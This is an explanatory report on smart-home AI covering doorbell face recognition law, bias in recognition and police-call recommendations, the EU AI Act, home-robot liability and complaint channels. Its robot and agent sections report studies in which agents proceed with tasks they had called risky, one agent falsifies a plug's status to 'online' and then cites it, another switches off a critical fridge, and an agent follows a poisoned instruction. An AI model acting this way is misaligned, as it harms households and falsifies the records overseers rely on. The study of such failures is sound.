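Ring's deletion rules have become somewhat stricter since its 2025 answers. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* reports that Ring now removes an unnamed profile after 30 days without a match, and any profile after 180. A courier who calls every six weeks would therefore have their profile deleted between visits unless the owner had named them. Sigwalt's lawyers doubt that the limits always hold, because owners who cancel a subscription can apparently resume it later with their saved profiles.

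The companies say they protect the data and make the features optional, and Ring says it does not use the faceprints to train its models. These safeguards are useful for the owner, but they don't answer the objection that only the owner had a choice. A manufacturer could go further by immediately discarding any faceprint that matches nobody in the library. Owners would lose only the ability to recognise people they had never named, though the device would still scan strangers.

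That design might also be safer legally. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington rejected a claim by a man who had never used Facebook but appeared in other people's photos. Facebook had converted his face into numbers to check it against its users, but the court found that those numbers could not identify him. That defence is harder to make for a doorbell that keeps an unnamed profile to recognise the same person next week.

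### Where the law requires consent

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to notify people in writing and get their written release before it collects their face geometry. A person can sue a company that violates their rights under the Act for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that the person suing does not have to show any further harm. A company that negligently scanned 100,000 people's faces without consent could therefore owe $100 million.

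Neither Ring nor Google offers its face recognition feature in Illinois. Ring also excludes Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon. Portland bans businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. Google lists only Illinois on its help page and calls the restriction a precaution.

| Place | Is consent required before making a faceprint? | Who can enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, in writing | The person scanned |
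| Texas | Yes, if the purpose is commercial | The state attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |
| Virginia | Yes, but the law excludes data generated from video | The state attorney general |
| US states with no biometric or general privacy law | No general rule | Nobody, unless an older law applies |
| EU and UK | Usually, and it must be explicit | The regulator and the person scanned |

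The plaintiffs argue that the exclusions prove the companies could respect people's rights elsewhere and choose not to. The exclusions show that a manufacturer can switch the feature off by location at little cost, but not that it broke the law where it left the feature on. A company may obey a strict statute in one state without admitting that the same rule applies in another.

Google's decision to keep its feature available in Texas is surprising, given that the state sued the company in 2022 for collecting face and voice data without consent. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the claim covered Face Match on the Nest Hub Max, a smart home display. Google paid Texas $1.375 billion, according to Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), a filing by lawyers suing the company in another case. The payment also covered other products, including Google Photos. Texans whose faces Google had scanned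 could not have brought that case themselves.

In the EU and the UK, the GDPR gives faceprints used for identification the same special protection as health records. A manufacturer normally needs explicit consent from the person it scans, even if the owner is exempt. Ring launched Familiar Faces in the UK in April 2026, and there too it reminds owners to get visitors' consent. It is doubtful that Ring can pass its own duty to get consent on to owners this way.

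None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy for matches. The plaintiffs complain that the companies collected their face data, not that a camera misidentified them. Even if they win, a courier whom a doorbell mistakes for a thief would need a separate legal claim.

### Do the errors fall evenly?

Neither Amazon nor Google appears to have published error rates by demographic group for its doorbells, so the best evidence comes from other systems. In 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST ran the largest test of how face recognition errors vary by group, using 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. In US police photographs, the rates were highest for Native Americans, and higher for Black and Asian people than for white people. Women had more false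 matches than men. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches when searching a large collection, so the disparity is not inevitable.

Those results are seven years old, and Amazon did not submit an algorithm. A more recent test shows that large gaps persist in at least one system in use. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search custody photographs, and the government published the results in December 2025. Among people who were not in the collection, the software wrongly suggested a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people at one match threshold. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

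Police leaders had ordered a higher threshold to reduce this bias. The Guardian reported that they reversed the order after the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. A doorbell compares faces with a few dozen others instead of millions, so its false match rates are probably much lower. But its manufacturer is also tempted to keep the threshold low, because customers notice when a camera fails to recognise their sister and seldom learn that it mislabelled a stranger.

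Speech recognition has had a similar problem. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five companies have since replaced those systems, so these figures don't describe their current ones.

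A 2025 research competition, the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge, suggests that developers can greatly reduce such gaps by collecting enough speech from neglected groups. Teams used more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with speech disabilities. The best entry got about 8% of words wrong, and 12 of the 22 teams beat a widely used general-purpose system. Accurate speech recognition is a safety feature for people who rely on a smart speaker to call for help after a fall.

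### Should the camera call the police?

A camera that writes descriptions of what it sees can misjudge people without identifying them. In the best-known test, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Shomik Jain, Dana Calacci and Ashia Wilson gave 928 videos that Ring owners had posted online to three AI models of the time, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the models whether each video showed a crime happening and whether the owner should call the police.

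About 39% of the videos showed a crime, but the models nearly always answered that there was none or that it was unclear. They still recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos, depending on the model. A householder who followed this advice would have called the police about many people whom the same model had not identified as committing a crime.

The researchers then compared the answers with the skin tone of the people filmed and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Skin tone made no significant difference to the recommendations. But after the researchers allowed for other factors, some models were less likely to recommend calling the police in mostly white neighbourhoods. The models' only information about the neighbourhood was the video, which usually showed a few metres around a front door. In whiter areas they tended to mention delivery workers, and elsewhere they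 more often wrote about people casing the property.

All three models are long out of date, and no manufacturer had put these prompts into a doorbell. The method is still useful because it revealed a bias that a simpler test would have missed. All three models would have looked fair to a manufacturer that checked only whether its camera treated darker and lighter skin alike.

Later tests have mostly measured accuracy. For *SmartHome-Bench* (2025), Zhao and colleagues collected 1,203 home-camera videos, labelled what was unusual in each, and tested several leading models. The models had significant difficulty detecting unusual events, although making them check their answers against a list of rules improved accuracy by about 12%. The video categories included wildlife, baby monitoring and the care of older people, so the results cannot show whether the models judged some visitors more harshly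 than others.

Product reviews provide less systematic evidence. In 2025 Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica tried Google's AI camera summaries at home, and one mistook a dog in the family room for a deer. Newer models are much better at understanding video, but that doesn't show that they are fair. A useful test would show a current camera the same behaviour by different people on different streets and compare the number of alerts.

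### Why a biased alert has no obvious culprit

A biased alert can involve a model supplier that trained on unbalanced data, a manufacturer that chose the threshold or wrote the instructions, and an owner who called the police without watching the clip. The person accused usually sees only what the owner did. They also see only one error, but detecting bias requires measuring error rates across thousands of visits, which the manufacturer is best placed to do.

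In the invented household above, people in the badly served group received 11 false matches, but would have received one at the rate for everyone else. The model's bias therefore caused about ten of these, but nobody can say which ten. A regulator could act on those numbers, but a court usually wants to know what caused the claimant's own loss.

Discrimination law would not easily help a passer-by or courier whom a doorbell camera judges wrongly. In the UK, the EU and the US, it mainly covers relationships such as work, housing and the sale of goods and services. A landlord whose entrance camera keeps rejecting Black tenants may well be breaking it, as may a shop whose cameras single out Asian customers. But a householder has no such relationship with a passer-by, and a courier is not the doorbell manufacturer's customer.

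Domestic workers have more protection. Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to a nanny's employer, so a nanny dismissed because of a biased camera could bring a claim. The main US law on discrimination at work applies only to employers with at least 15 staff, which excludes almost every family. A separate federal law against race discrimination in contracts covers employers of any size, but the worker must prove that the discrimination was intentional.

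The need to show intent also limits laws against malicious calls to the police. Since 2020, San Francisco has let people sue someone who calls the police on them in order to discriminate. An owner who trusts an AI alert in good faith and calls the police does not intend to discriminate, even if the alert was biased.

In December 2023 the FTC accused the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian areas. Staff followed people around shops and accused them in front of their families. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The FTC criticised the company, as the user of the system, for failing to test its accuracy or train staff properly. A family with a face-recognition doorbell has no comparable duty to test it, so that responsibility would have to rest with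 the manufacturer.

### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. It bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones and imposes light duties or none on most others. A household camera can fall into different classes depending on what its manufacturer designed it to do.

| System in the home | Likely class under the Act |
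|---|---|
| Doorbell that names visitors from a library of faces | Probably high-risk, as remote biometric identification |
| Lock that checks the face a resident presents to it | Not high-risk if it only confirms who the resident is |
| Camera that infers whether a visitor is angry or afraid | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
| Camera sold for assessing a nanny's work | High-risk, because it evaluates workers |
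| Camera that writes general descriptions of events | Usually not high-risk |
| AI that controls the safety shut-off on a gas boiler | Often high-risk, as a safety component |

The doorbell is the entry most open to dispute. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Familiar-face features fit this definition. A manufacturer could argue that the Act's introductory text describes systems that typically watch many people at once, and that a library of 50 friends is too small to count as a reference database. But the definition sets no minimum size, and a feature that scans everyone who approaches a house is much like one that scans people in a queue.

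Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Providers must assess the risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and measure accuracy. They must also write usable instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep checking it after the sale. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

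A remote biometric identification system must also be able to log when someone used it, which database it searched and which images produced a match. The misidentified courier needs similar records.

The Act does not give the courier a right to see them, and its other protections apply only when there is a deployer, a term the Act defines narrowly to exclude private use. A landlord who installs face recognition at an entrance is a deployer and must supervise it, but the family upstairs is not a deployer when it uses the same technology in its doorbell.

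This exclusion removes two safeguards that would matter to the courier. The first bars deployers from acting on a remote identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second lets people ask a deployer to explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. Without these safeguards, a householder can accuse the courier based on one alert and need not explain anything under the Act.

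Providers are better placed than households to prevent harm from false matches, because families cannot reasonably be expected to find two trained reviewers before answering the door. A manufacturer could show the account holder how certain a match is, display the live picture beside the saved one, and warn against accusing anyone solely because the device named them. The duties to design for human oversight and to reduce foreseeable risks arguably require such measures, even though nobody in the house counts as a deployer.

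### The 2026 delay

The rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and worker evaluation were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU adopted that summer moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as the boiler's shut-off, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late.

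The bans have applied since February 2025 and were not part of the delay. One bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a manufacturer should not sell a camera for judging a nanny's mood.

The delay could have a lasting effect because most high-risk systems already on the market when the Act's rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that launches a face recognition feature in 2026 may not have to test it for bias under the Act in 2028, unless it has significantly redesigned the feature by then. Doorbell software changes often, so many features should eventually come under the rules, but the manufacturer will usually be the first to decide whether an update is significant.

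## Who answers when an AI assistant or home robot does something nobody intended?

An assistant that controls the heating or a robot that tidies the kitchen can act on a mistake before anyone notices. When a doorbell misidentifies a visitor, a person still decides what to do about it.

### From a request to a command

For years, most home automation followed fixed rules. An owner might write "if the front door opens after 11 pm, turn on the hall light", and the system would do that every time. When a rule went wrong, the owner could read it and usually find the mistake. Early voice assistants were almost as rigid. In Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), an article republished from The Verge, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech calls them "template matchers", because they detected a keyword such as "play" and expected one to three more words of a known kind.

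A language model composes the command afresh. Home Assistant, a free platform for controlling devices from different makers, publishes the steps. Its page on connecting Claude models, Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, adds what the owner can set. A spoken request goes through four stages:

1. The software compares the sentence with any fixed phrases the owner has set up. If one matches, the fixed rule answers and the model never receives the sentence.
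2. Otherwise, the model receives the request, the owner's written instructions and a list of tools, which are actions such as switching on a light. With the standard tools, it can reach only the devices that the owner has made available, and it cannot perform administrative tasks.
3. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details to go with it, such as the bedroom lamp at 30% brightness.
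4. Home Assistant checks the format of those details, runs the command and returns the result to the model, which can then use another tool or answer the owner.

The format check would reject a brightness of "purple", but it would not reject an order to heat an empty house in July.

This arrangement lets an assistant handle requests that no rule covers. Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, can respond to "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" by adjusting the lights and the thermostat. But language models involve some randomness, so the same words may produce a different command tomorrow. The owner can also affect the result without realising it. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that the model uses the owner's description of a script, a saved sequence of actions, to determine when to run it. A vague description of a script that unlocks the front door could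 therefore lead the model to run it at the wrong time.

### Failures in real use

Many reported failures have been merely annoying. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a reviewer at The Verge, wrote in late 2025 that Alexa+ had repeatedly failed to run her coffee machine and had given a different reason almost every time.

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug, which could have killed her. Alexa had found the idea on a website. The girl did not try it, and Amazon said it had fixed the error. More generally, text from outsiders can lead an assistant to do things its owner never asked for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a poisoned instruction and refunds the wrong person.

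In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a small child at a public demonstration. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, identifies it as a Unitree G1 and argues that people should reconsider bringing such early robots into their homes. The engineers' claim would not help the manufacturer much in a European product liability case, because a robot can work as designed and still be defective. The organisers may share the blame if they let a child stand within reach.

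AI appliances also fail for ordinary reasons. In September 2026 Samsung customers complained of spoiled food after an update disabled their smart fridges, according to a headline on Fortune's *smart home* page. Their claim would concern a faulty update, so it would not depend on what an AI model did.

### Agents that recognise a danger and go ahead

Home robots are still too rare for accident statistics to be much use, so the best evidence comes from simulation. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test called LBJ-Bench at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They used hazards from housing and product safety standards and from home-insurance surveys to create 91 scenes in which following an instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. Another 12 scenes involved similar actions with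 nothing at risk, to distinguish careful robots from those that refuse everything or cannot do the job.

The researchers tested twelve agents and eight robot policies. The agents used general-purpose vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text, to choose movements such as picking up an object. The policies were specialised models that turn a camera picture and a short command directly into arm movements. The simulator recorded harm when the dangerous arrangement occurred, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner.

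When Chang and colleagues asked the agents whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve said yes for more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. When the same agents controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. The agents refused because of the danger in 27% of episodes and caused harm in 37%. In the rest, they failed for other reasons, such as being unable to grasp the object. The table gives results for six of the agents.

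| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when controlling the robot | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |

Sonnet and Luna are faster, cheaper models from the companies that make Fable and Astra. Chang and colleagues included such models because they are more likely to control a robot in practice. A robot maker that uses one to save money may be choosing a higher risk, and the buyer will probably never know which model the robot uses.

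In 49% of the harmful episodes, the agent's written notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The figure was 70% when no living thing was at risk, as with a lit burner. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, noted a danger and went ahead anyway in 68% of its harmful episodes. In one case, it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby".

The robot policies almost never refused a dangerous task. Most caused little harm because they could rarely complete the task. When the researchers trained one on harmless examples of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%. Robots may become more dangerous as they become more competent, unless developers also train them not to carry out dangerous tasks.

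### What can a simulation show about liability?

LBJ-Bench cannot prove that a particular robot caused a particular fire. The simulator had no heat or flames, and the agents ran on the researchers' own control software, with the models' reasoning set to low. A manufacturer could fairly reply that its product has safeguards the test lacked. The 37% figure also covers only dangerous scenes, and most requests in a real kitchen are harmless.

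The results matter more for what a manufacturer should have foreseen and could have done. *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, a guide from the Canadian law firm Torys, notes that the range of foreseeable harm may change as people learn more about AI's risks. Now that leading models have put a tissue box on a lit burner in a published test, a robot maker will struggle to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable.

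Courts get less help from formal standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on safety standards lagged behind the technology. A manufacturer may therefore meet every existing standard without having tested for this kind of mistake.

The simulation also suggests some simple precautions. Reminding the agents that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut harm from 37% to 30%. That reminder might not stop a robot from putting a box on a burner, but a manufacturer could also have the robot's model assess whether each job is risky before the robot starts it. GPT-6 Astra called 89% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked. If the robot stopped whenever the model called a job risky, at most 11% of those instructions would go ahead, compared with the 39% that ended in harm. The manufacturer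 would need to check how often this also stopped harmless jobs, because owners would soon switch off a robot that refused ordinary tasks such as putting away knives.

### The plug that was never online

Household agents can also corrupt the information that people use to check on them. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave agents control of a working Home Assistant system with simulated devices, then simulated a power cut. They tested nine models, none of them a current flagship, across 810 runs with four hours' warning, one hour's warning or no warning. The agents had to charge an electric car that could power the house, keep essential devices running and restore everything afterwards.

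With its original instructions, Qwen3.8-27b, which is small enough to run on a home computer, fixed 94% of the faults after the power returned, while GPT-5-nano fixed 20%. In one run, a television's smart plug did not reconnect, and GPT-5-mini sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online". It later relied on that entry as evidence that the plug was working. In another run, gpt-oss-20b switched off a fridge that the system had labelled as critical.

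A dead television plug matters little, but Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez warn that the same behaviour could give false information about a medical device or a security camera. A family away from home might trust the app instead of asking a neighbour to check.

Whoever chooses an agent's tools sets a limit on the damage it can do. The false entry was possible because the researchers had given the agents more than 90 tools, with enough access to send messages on the network that reports each device's status. The standard interface for AI models in Home Assistant is much narrower. Another paper, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), reports avoiding that interface because it was too limited in scope and excluded administrative tasks.

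The written instructions also affected the results. After an automated process rewrote them, Qwen3.8-27b kept more charge in the car's battery (28% instead of 20%) but met only 62% of essential devices' demand for power, down from 84%. The model hadn't changed, so its supplier could reasonably blame the instructions for the drop in power to essential devices.

### A tissue box on a lit hob

In a hypothetical case, a family in Rotterdam buys a kitchen robot in 2027. The robot maker built the arm and cameras and rents a vision-language model from a model supplier. An app developer sells the family a tidying add-on that instructs the robot to move things to the nearest free surface. One evening the father takes a pan off the hob, forgets to turn off the burner, tells the robot to clear the table and goes to answer the door. The robot puts a box of tissues on the lit burner, and the fire does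 €30,000 of damage to the kitchen.

| Party | What it decided | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | How to train and test the model | That the model may carry out instructions it would call risky if asked |
| Robot maker | Which model, sensors and safety checks to use | That a kitchen robot will encounter lit hobs |
| App developer | To send objects to the nearest free surface | That a hob can look like a free surface |
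| Father | To give the order and leave the room with the burner on | That a lit burner is dangerous, but probably not that the robot would put paper on it |

Courts usually ask whether a party could foresee the general kind of harm, even if it did not predict the exact sequence of events. All four could foresee a fire, but they had very different chances to prevent one. The father could have turned off the burner in a second, but people often forget to, and a kitchen robot has to cope with that. Watching the robot for ten minutes a day would take about 60 hours a year and defeat the purpose of owning it.

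The robot maker could have used a fixed rule that stops the arm from ever putting anything on a hot surface. Suppose the rule needs a €15 heat sensor, and without it one robot in 1,000 causes a €30,000 fire during its life. The expected loss is €30 per robot, so the sensor is worth fitting. The rule would also work with any model and any add-on, which makes the robot maker the cheapest cost avoider.

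None of the companies could escape responsibility by blaming the robot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Torys notes that companies can be responsible for a chatbot's mistakes because it is not a separate legal entity. Under a similar rule in California, Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The word "used" extends the rule to an owner whose robot injures a guest. Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

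### Is the model a defective component?

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes the supplier of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer. A cracked valve is clearly defective, but it is harder to say whether a model is defective if it does other tasks well, such as writing emails, and occasionally puts paper on a burner.

The family could argue that the model failed at something it could do, since leading models can usually identify such dangers when asked, and that rival models caused much less harm in the same scenes. The supplier would answer that it sold a general-purpose model, that all such models make mistakes, and that the robot maker connected it to an arm without a basic heat check. The supplier's answer seems stronger if the supplier made no promises about robots, but it would be much weaker if the supplier had advertised the model for household robots or sold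 a version trained for them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses a similar distinction, under which agents built or adapted for a particular field would have to meet a higher standard than general-purpose agents used in that field.

The most useful American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's death and also sued Google, alleging that the app's model originated there. The court explained that under Florida law a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

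The judge let the claim against Google proceed because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and tailored computing services to the company's needs. An allegation that the app merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public would not have been enough. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong, partly because of alleged internal reports about the dangers of its models. By the same reasoning, a model supplier that helps a robot maker adapt its model, and has seen boxes left on burners in its own tests, is in a worse legal position than one that sells the same access to everybody.

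The judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling establishes very little about what Google did. Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

English law may be more favourable to suppliers. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that the Ministry of Justice supports, published a statement on how existing law applies to AI harms. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Each published test like LBJ-Bench narrows that protection by making more harms foreseeable. The statement does not bind the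 courts, as Pinsent Masons noted of the draft.

### How contracts move the cost

If a court orders the robot maker to pay the family €30,000, the maker's contracts determine how much it can recover from the others. Suppose it pays the model supplier €2 a month for each of 10,000 robots, and the supplier's terms limit its liability to one year's fees. The limit is then €240,000, which covers eight such fires, and the robot maker bears the whole cost of any more. The app developer may have promised to cover any losses its add-on causes, but a firm with two employees and no insurance could not pay many such claims.

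The robot maker would probably also want to tell owners to supervise the robot at all times and accept the risk. Such terms would not limit its liability under the Directive, but they could help it argue that the father was careless. A court may still give little weight to a warning that nobody could follow in practice.

People who build their own systems have less protection. Home Assistant tells individuals who connect Claude that Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service apply even to personal use. EU consumer law depends on what a person is actually doing, so calling the terms commercial may not remove all their rights. But someone who connects a model to a second-hand robot arm can't sue a robot maker for leaving out a heat sensor, because they designed the system themselves.

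### What would the logs prove?

After the fire, each company could plausibly blame another, and the family would know only that the box ended up on the hob. They could settle most of the dispute with a good log.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Could the robot see that the burner was on? | The picture sent to the model | The robot maker, if the camera failed |
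| Why did the robot consider the hob? | The father's words and the add-on's full instructions | The app developer, if it treated hobs as free surfaces |
| What did the model choose? | The exact command and the model's version | The model supplier, if the picture and instructions were clear |
| Did anything check the command? | The result of each safety check | The robot maker, if there was none |
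| Did the family get a warning? | The time and wording of any alert | The father, if he ignored it |

In Home Assistant's design, each command already carries an identifier, the tool's name, the details the model supplied and the device where the request began. Storing that information would take very few resources, and the record would be far more reliable than the assistant's own account. Home Assistant warns that a model may say it will do something and then not do it, for instance when the owner has set too short a limit on its replies. In LBJ-Bench, the agents wrote their notes after choosing their actions, so a note might not give the real reason for a choice.

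The agent must not be able to alter the log. In the outage study, anyone who looked only at the plug's status would have thought it was working. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez learned what had happened because separate software had recorded the agent's steps.

The log also needs enough detail to be understood without the model. Anthropic retires older models, and Home Assistant users then have to choose a replacement. If the family's case reaches court in 2030, people outside the supplier may be unable to run the 2027 model again to test how it responds to a picture of a lit hob.

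Detailed logs could amount to a continuous recording of family life, which is a serious drawback. The robot could instead overwrite its recordings every few minutes and save them only after a collision, a smoke alarm or a request from someone in the room. Many cars already have recorders that save a few seconds of data around a crash.

The Directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence gives them a mixed incentive to keep logs, because a manufacturer that kept no logs has none to withhold. The family might still benefit from the presumption for technically complex cases. A clear duty to keep basic records would be fairer than a rule that leaves the least careful manufacturer with the least to disclose.

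### Should the owner answer for the agent?

The argument for making owners responsible comes mainly from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), someone who gives an agent wide discretion may regret it but must accept the agent's reasonable acts. An owner who tells an assistant to "keep the fridge stocked" has given it such discretion. If it buys too much milk, the shop has done nothing wrong and should not bear the loss. EU consumers can also cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but not purchases of food that spoils quickly.

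The owner also chooses the task, benefits from it and knows things about the home that no company does. If the fire spreads to the flat next door, the neighbour knows who owns the robot but not who trained its model. *The Agent Economy* (2026) uses the term "sponsor liability" for holding an agent's creator or operator fully responsible, and says this fits existing law but encourages sponsors to control their agents tightly. Tight control may be a good thing at home, because an owner who had to pay for any damage a robot caused might keep it away from the hob.

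The comparison with human agents does not hold when a robot causes physical harm. Employers are generally liable for their employees' careless acts at work, partly because they select, train and supervise them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) likewise assumes that a principal must have enough control over an agent before it becomes liable for it. The robot maker, not the family, selects the model, tests it, decides what it may touch and can change its behaviour overnight with an update. Even with human workers, a household that hires a competent independent plumber is not normally liable for damage the plumber carelessly causes next door.

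Unlike a human agent, who can be sued and has a reason to be careful, an AI agent has no money and owes nobody a legal duty. Someone else therefore has to take on the duty of care. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews the legal scholar Lior's argument for strict liability when AI agents cause harm, with manufacturers bearing a major share. Lior accepts that an agent can have several principals, including its developer and its deployer, who may be jointly liable.

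The seller should therefore normally pay when the robot fails to deal with a danger it could detect, such as a glowing burner. The owner should pay for choices only the owner could make, such as overriding a clear warning or giving the robot a job its instructions prohibit. Sellers can plan for this liability, even if they object that it makes them insurers for every untidy kitchen. They can measure how often their robots make such mistakes and add the expected cost to the price, or spend €15 on the sensor instead.

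An owner may also owe particular people duties that buying a robot does not remove. In English law, a family that employs a nanny must take reasonable care to keep her workplace safe, and cannot escape that duty by delegating it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce's final statement expanded its discussion of such non-delegable duties. If the robot injured the nanny, she could have a claim against the family for letting it work around her unsafely, as well as one against the manufacturer.

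The neighbour would benefit most from a rule about who pays first. Britain adopted one for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer compensate the injured person and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar rule for powerful home robots would spare the neighbour a dispute between four parties. It would also require owners to buy insurance, which seems excessive for a robot vacuum but reasonable for a machine that can lift a pan of boiling water.

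## Where can users report a problem, and what must happen next?

No single office handles all reports about smart homes. Lawmakers set up most of the channels below for one kind of harm each, so a person who picks the wrong one may never get an answer. After a kitchen fire, a family will probably call the fire brigade and then its insurer, but neither usually has to tell the authority that could recall the robot.

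| Problem | Where to report it | Who may report | Reply the law requires | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | The manufacturer's security contact | Anyone | In the UK, the manufacturer must say when it will acknowledge reports and give updates | Only if the manufacturer, the finder or an authority publishes it |
| Leaked or misused personal data (EU and UK) | Data protection authority | The person concerned, or a non-profit acting for them | Progress or outcome within three months | Sometimes |
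| Injury or risk of injury (US) | SaferProducts.gov, run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Consumers, health workers, officials and some others | No decision; the Commission normally forwards the report to the manufacturer within five business days | Usually, about ten business days later |
| Dangerous product (EU) | The European Commission's Safety Gate portal or a national authority | Anyone | No fixed deadline; the Commission passes reports to the countries concerned | Only the alerts that authorities issue |
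| Deceptive or unfair business practice (US) | The FTC's fraud-report website | Anyone | None | Only statistics |
| Breach of the EU AI Act | National market surveillance authority | Anyone | The authority must take the complaint into account | Not as a rule |
| The same loss to many people | A court, through a collective action | Approved organisations in the EU; an affected person in the US | A ruling, unless the parties settle | Mostly |
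| AI incident of wider interest | AI Incident Database, a non-profit project | Anyone | None; editors decide what to publish | Yes |

In the EU and the UK, an individual's most useful option is a complaint to the data protection authority. Guests, nannies and couriers can complain as well as the account holder, and the complaint can be about a neighbour's camera or a manufacturer's server. If the authority doesn't report on its progress within three months, the person can ask a court to intervene. A German owner can complain in Germany, but if the manufacturer has its EU headquarters in Ireland, the Irish authority will normally lead the investigation. Since June 2026, British companies have also had to run their own complaints process and acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

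Unusually, the Commission publishes individual reports on SaferProducts.gov. It withholds the reporter's name, and the manufacturer can add a comment or object that a report is inaccurate. A risk of injury is enough for a report, so a parent could use the site to warn others about a robot that dropped a pan beside a child, but a leaked video would not qualify. On Safety Gate, the public sees the authorities' alerts but not the consumer reports that may have prompted them.

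The FTC adds complaints to a database that law enforcement agencies across the country can search, so a report may help build a case years later. Because the FTC does not resolve individual complaints, someone who wants a refund for a camera that was less secure than advertised should also complain to the state attorney general, whose office may mediate.

Under the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to think a company has broken the Act may complain, including someone who doesn't own the device, such as a courier filmed by a doorbell. But most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so until then little in the Act covers home cameras. Once those rules apply, providers will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory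 matches might count even if nobody was hurt.

An individual in the EU who wants a collective action for consumers has to persuade an approved organisation, usually a consumer association, to bring one. Countries differ on whether the people affected must sign up to share in any compensation.

### Who will take a report of a security flaw?

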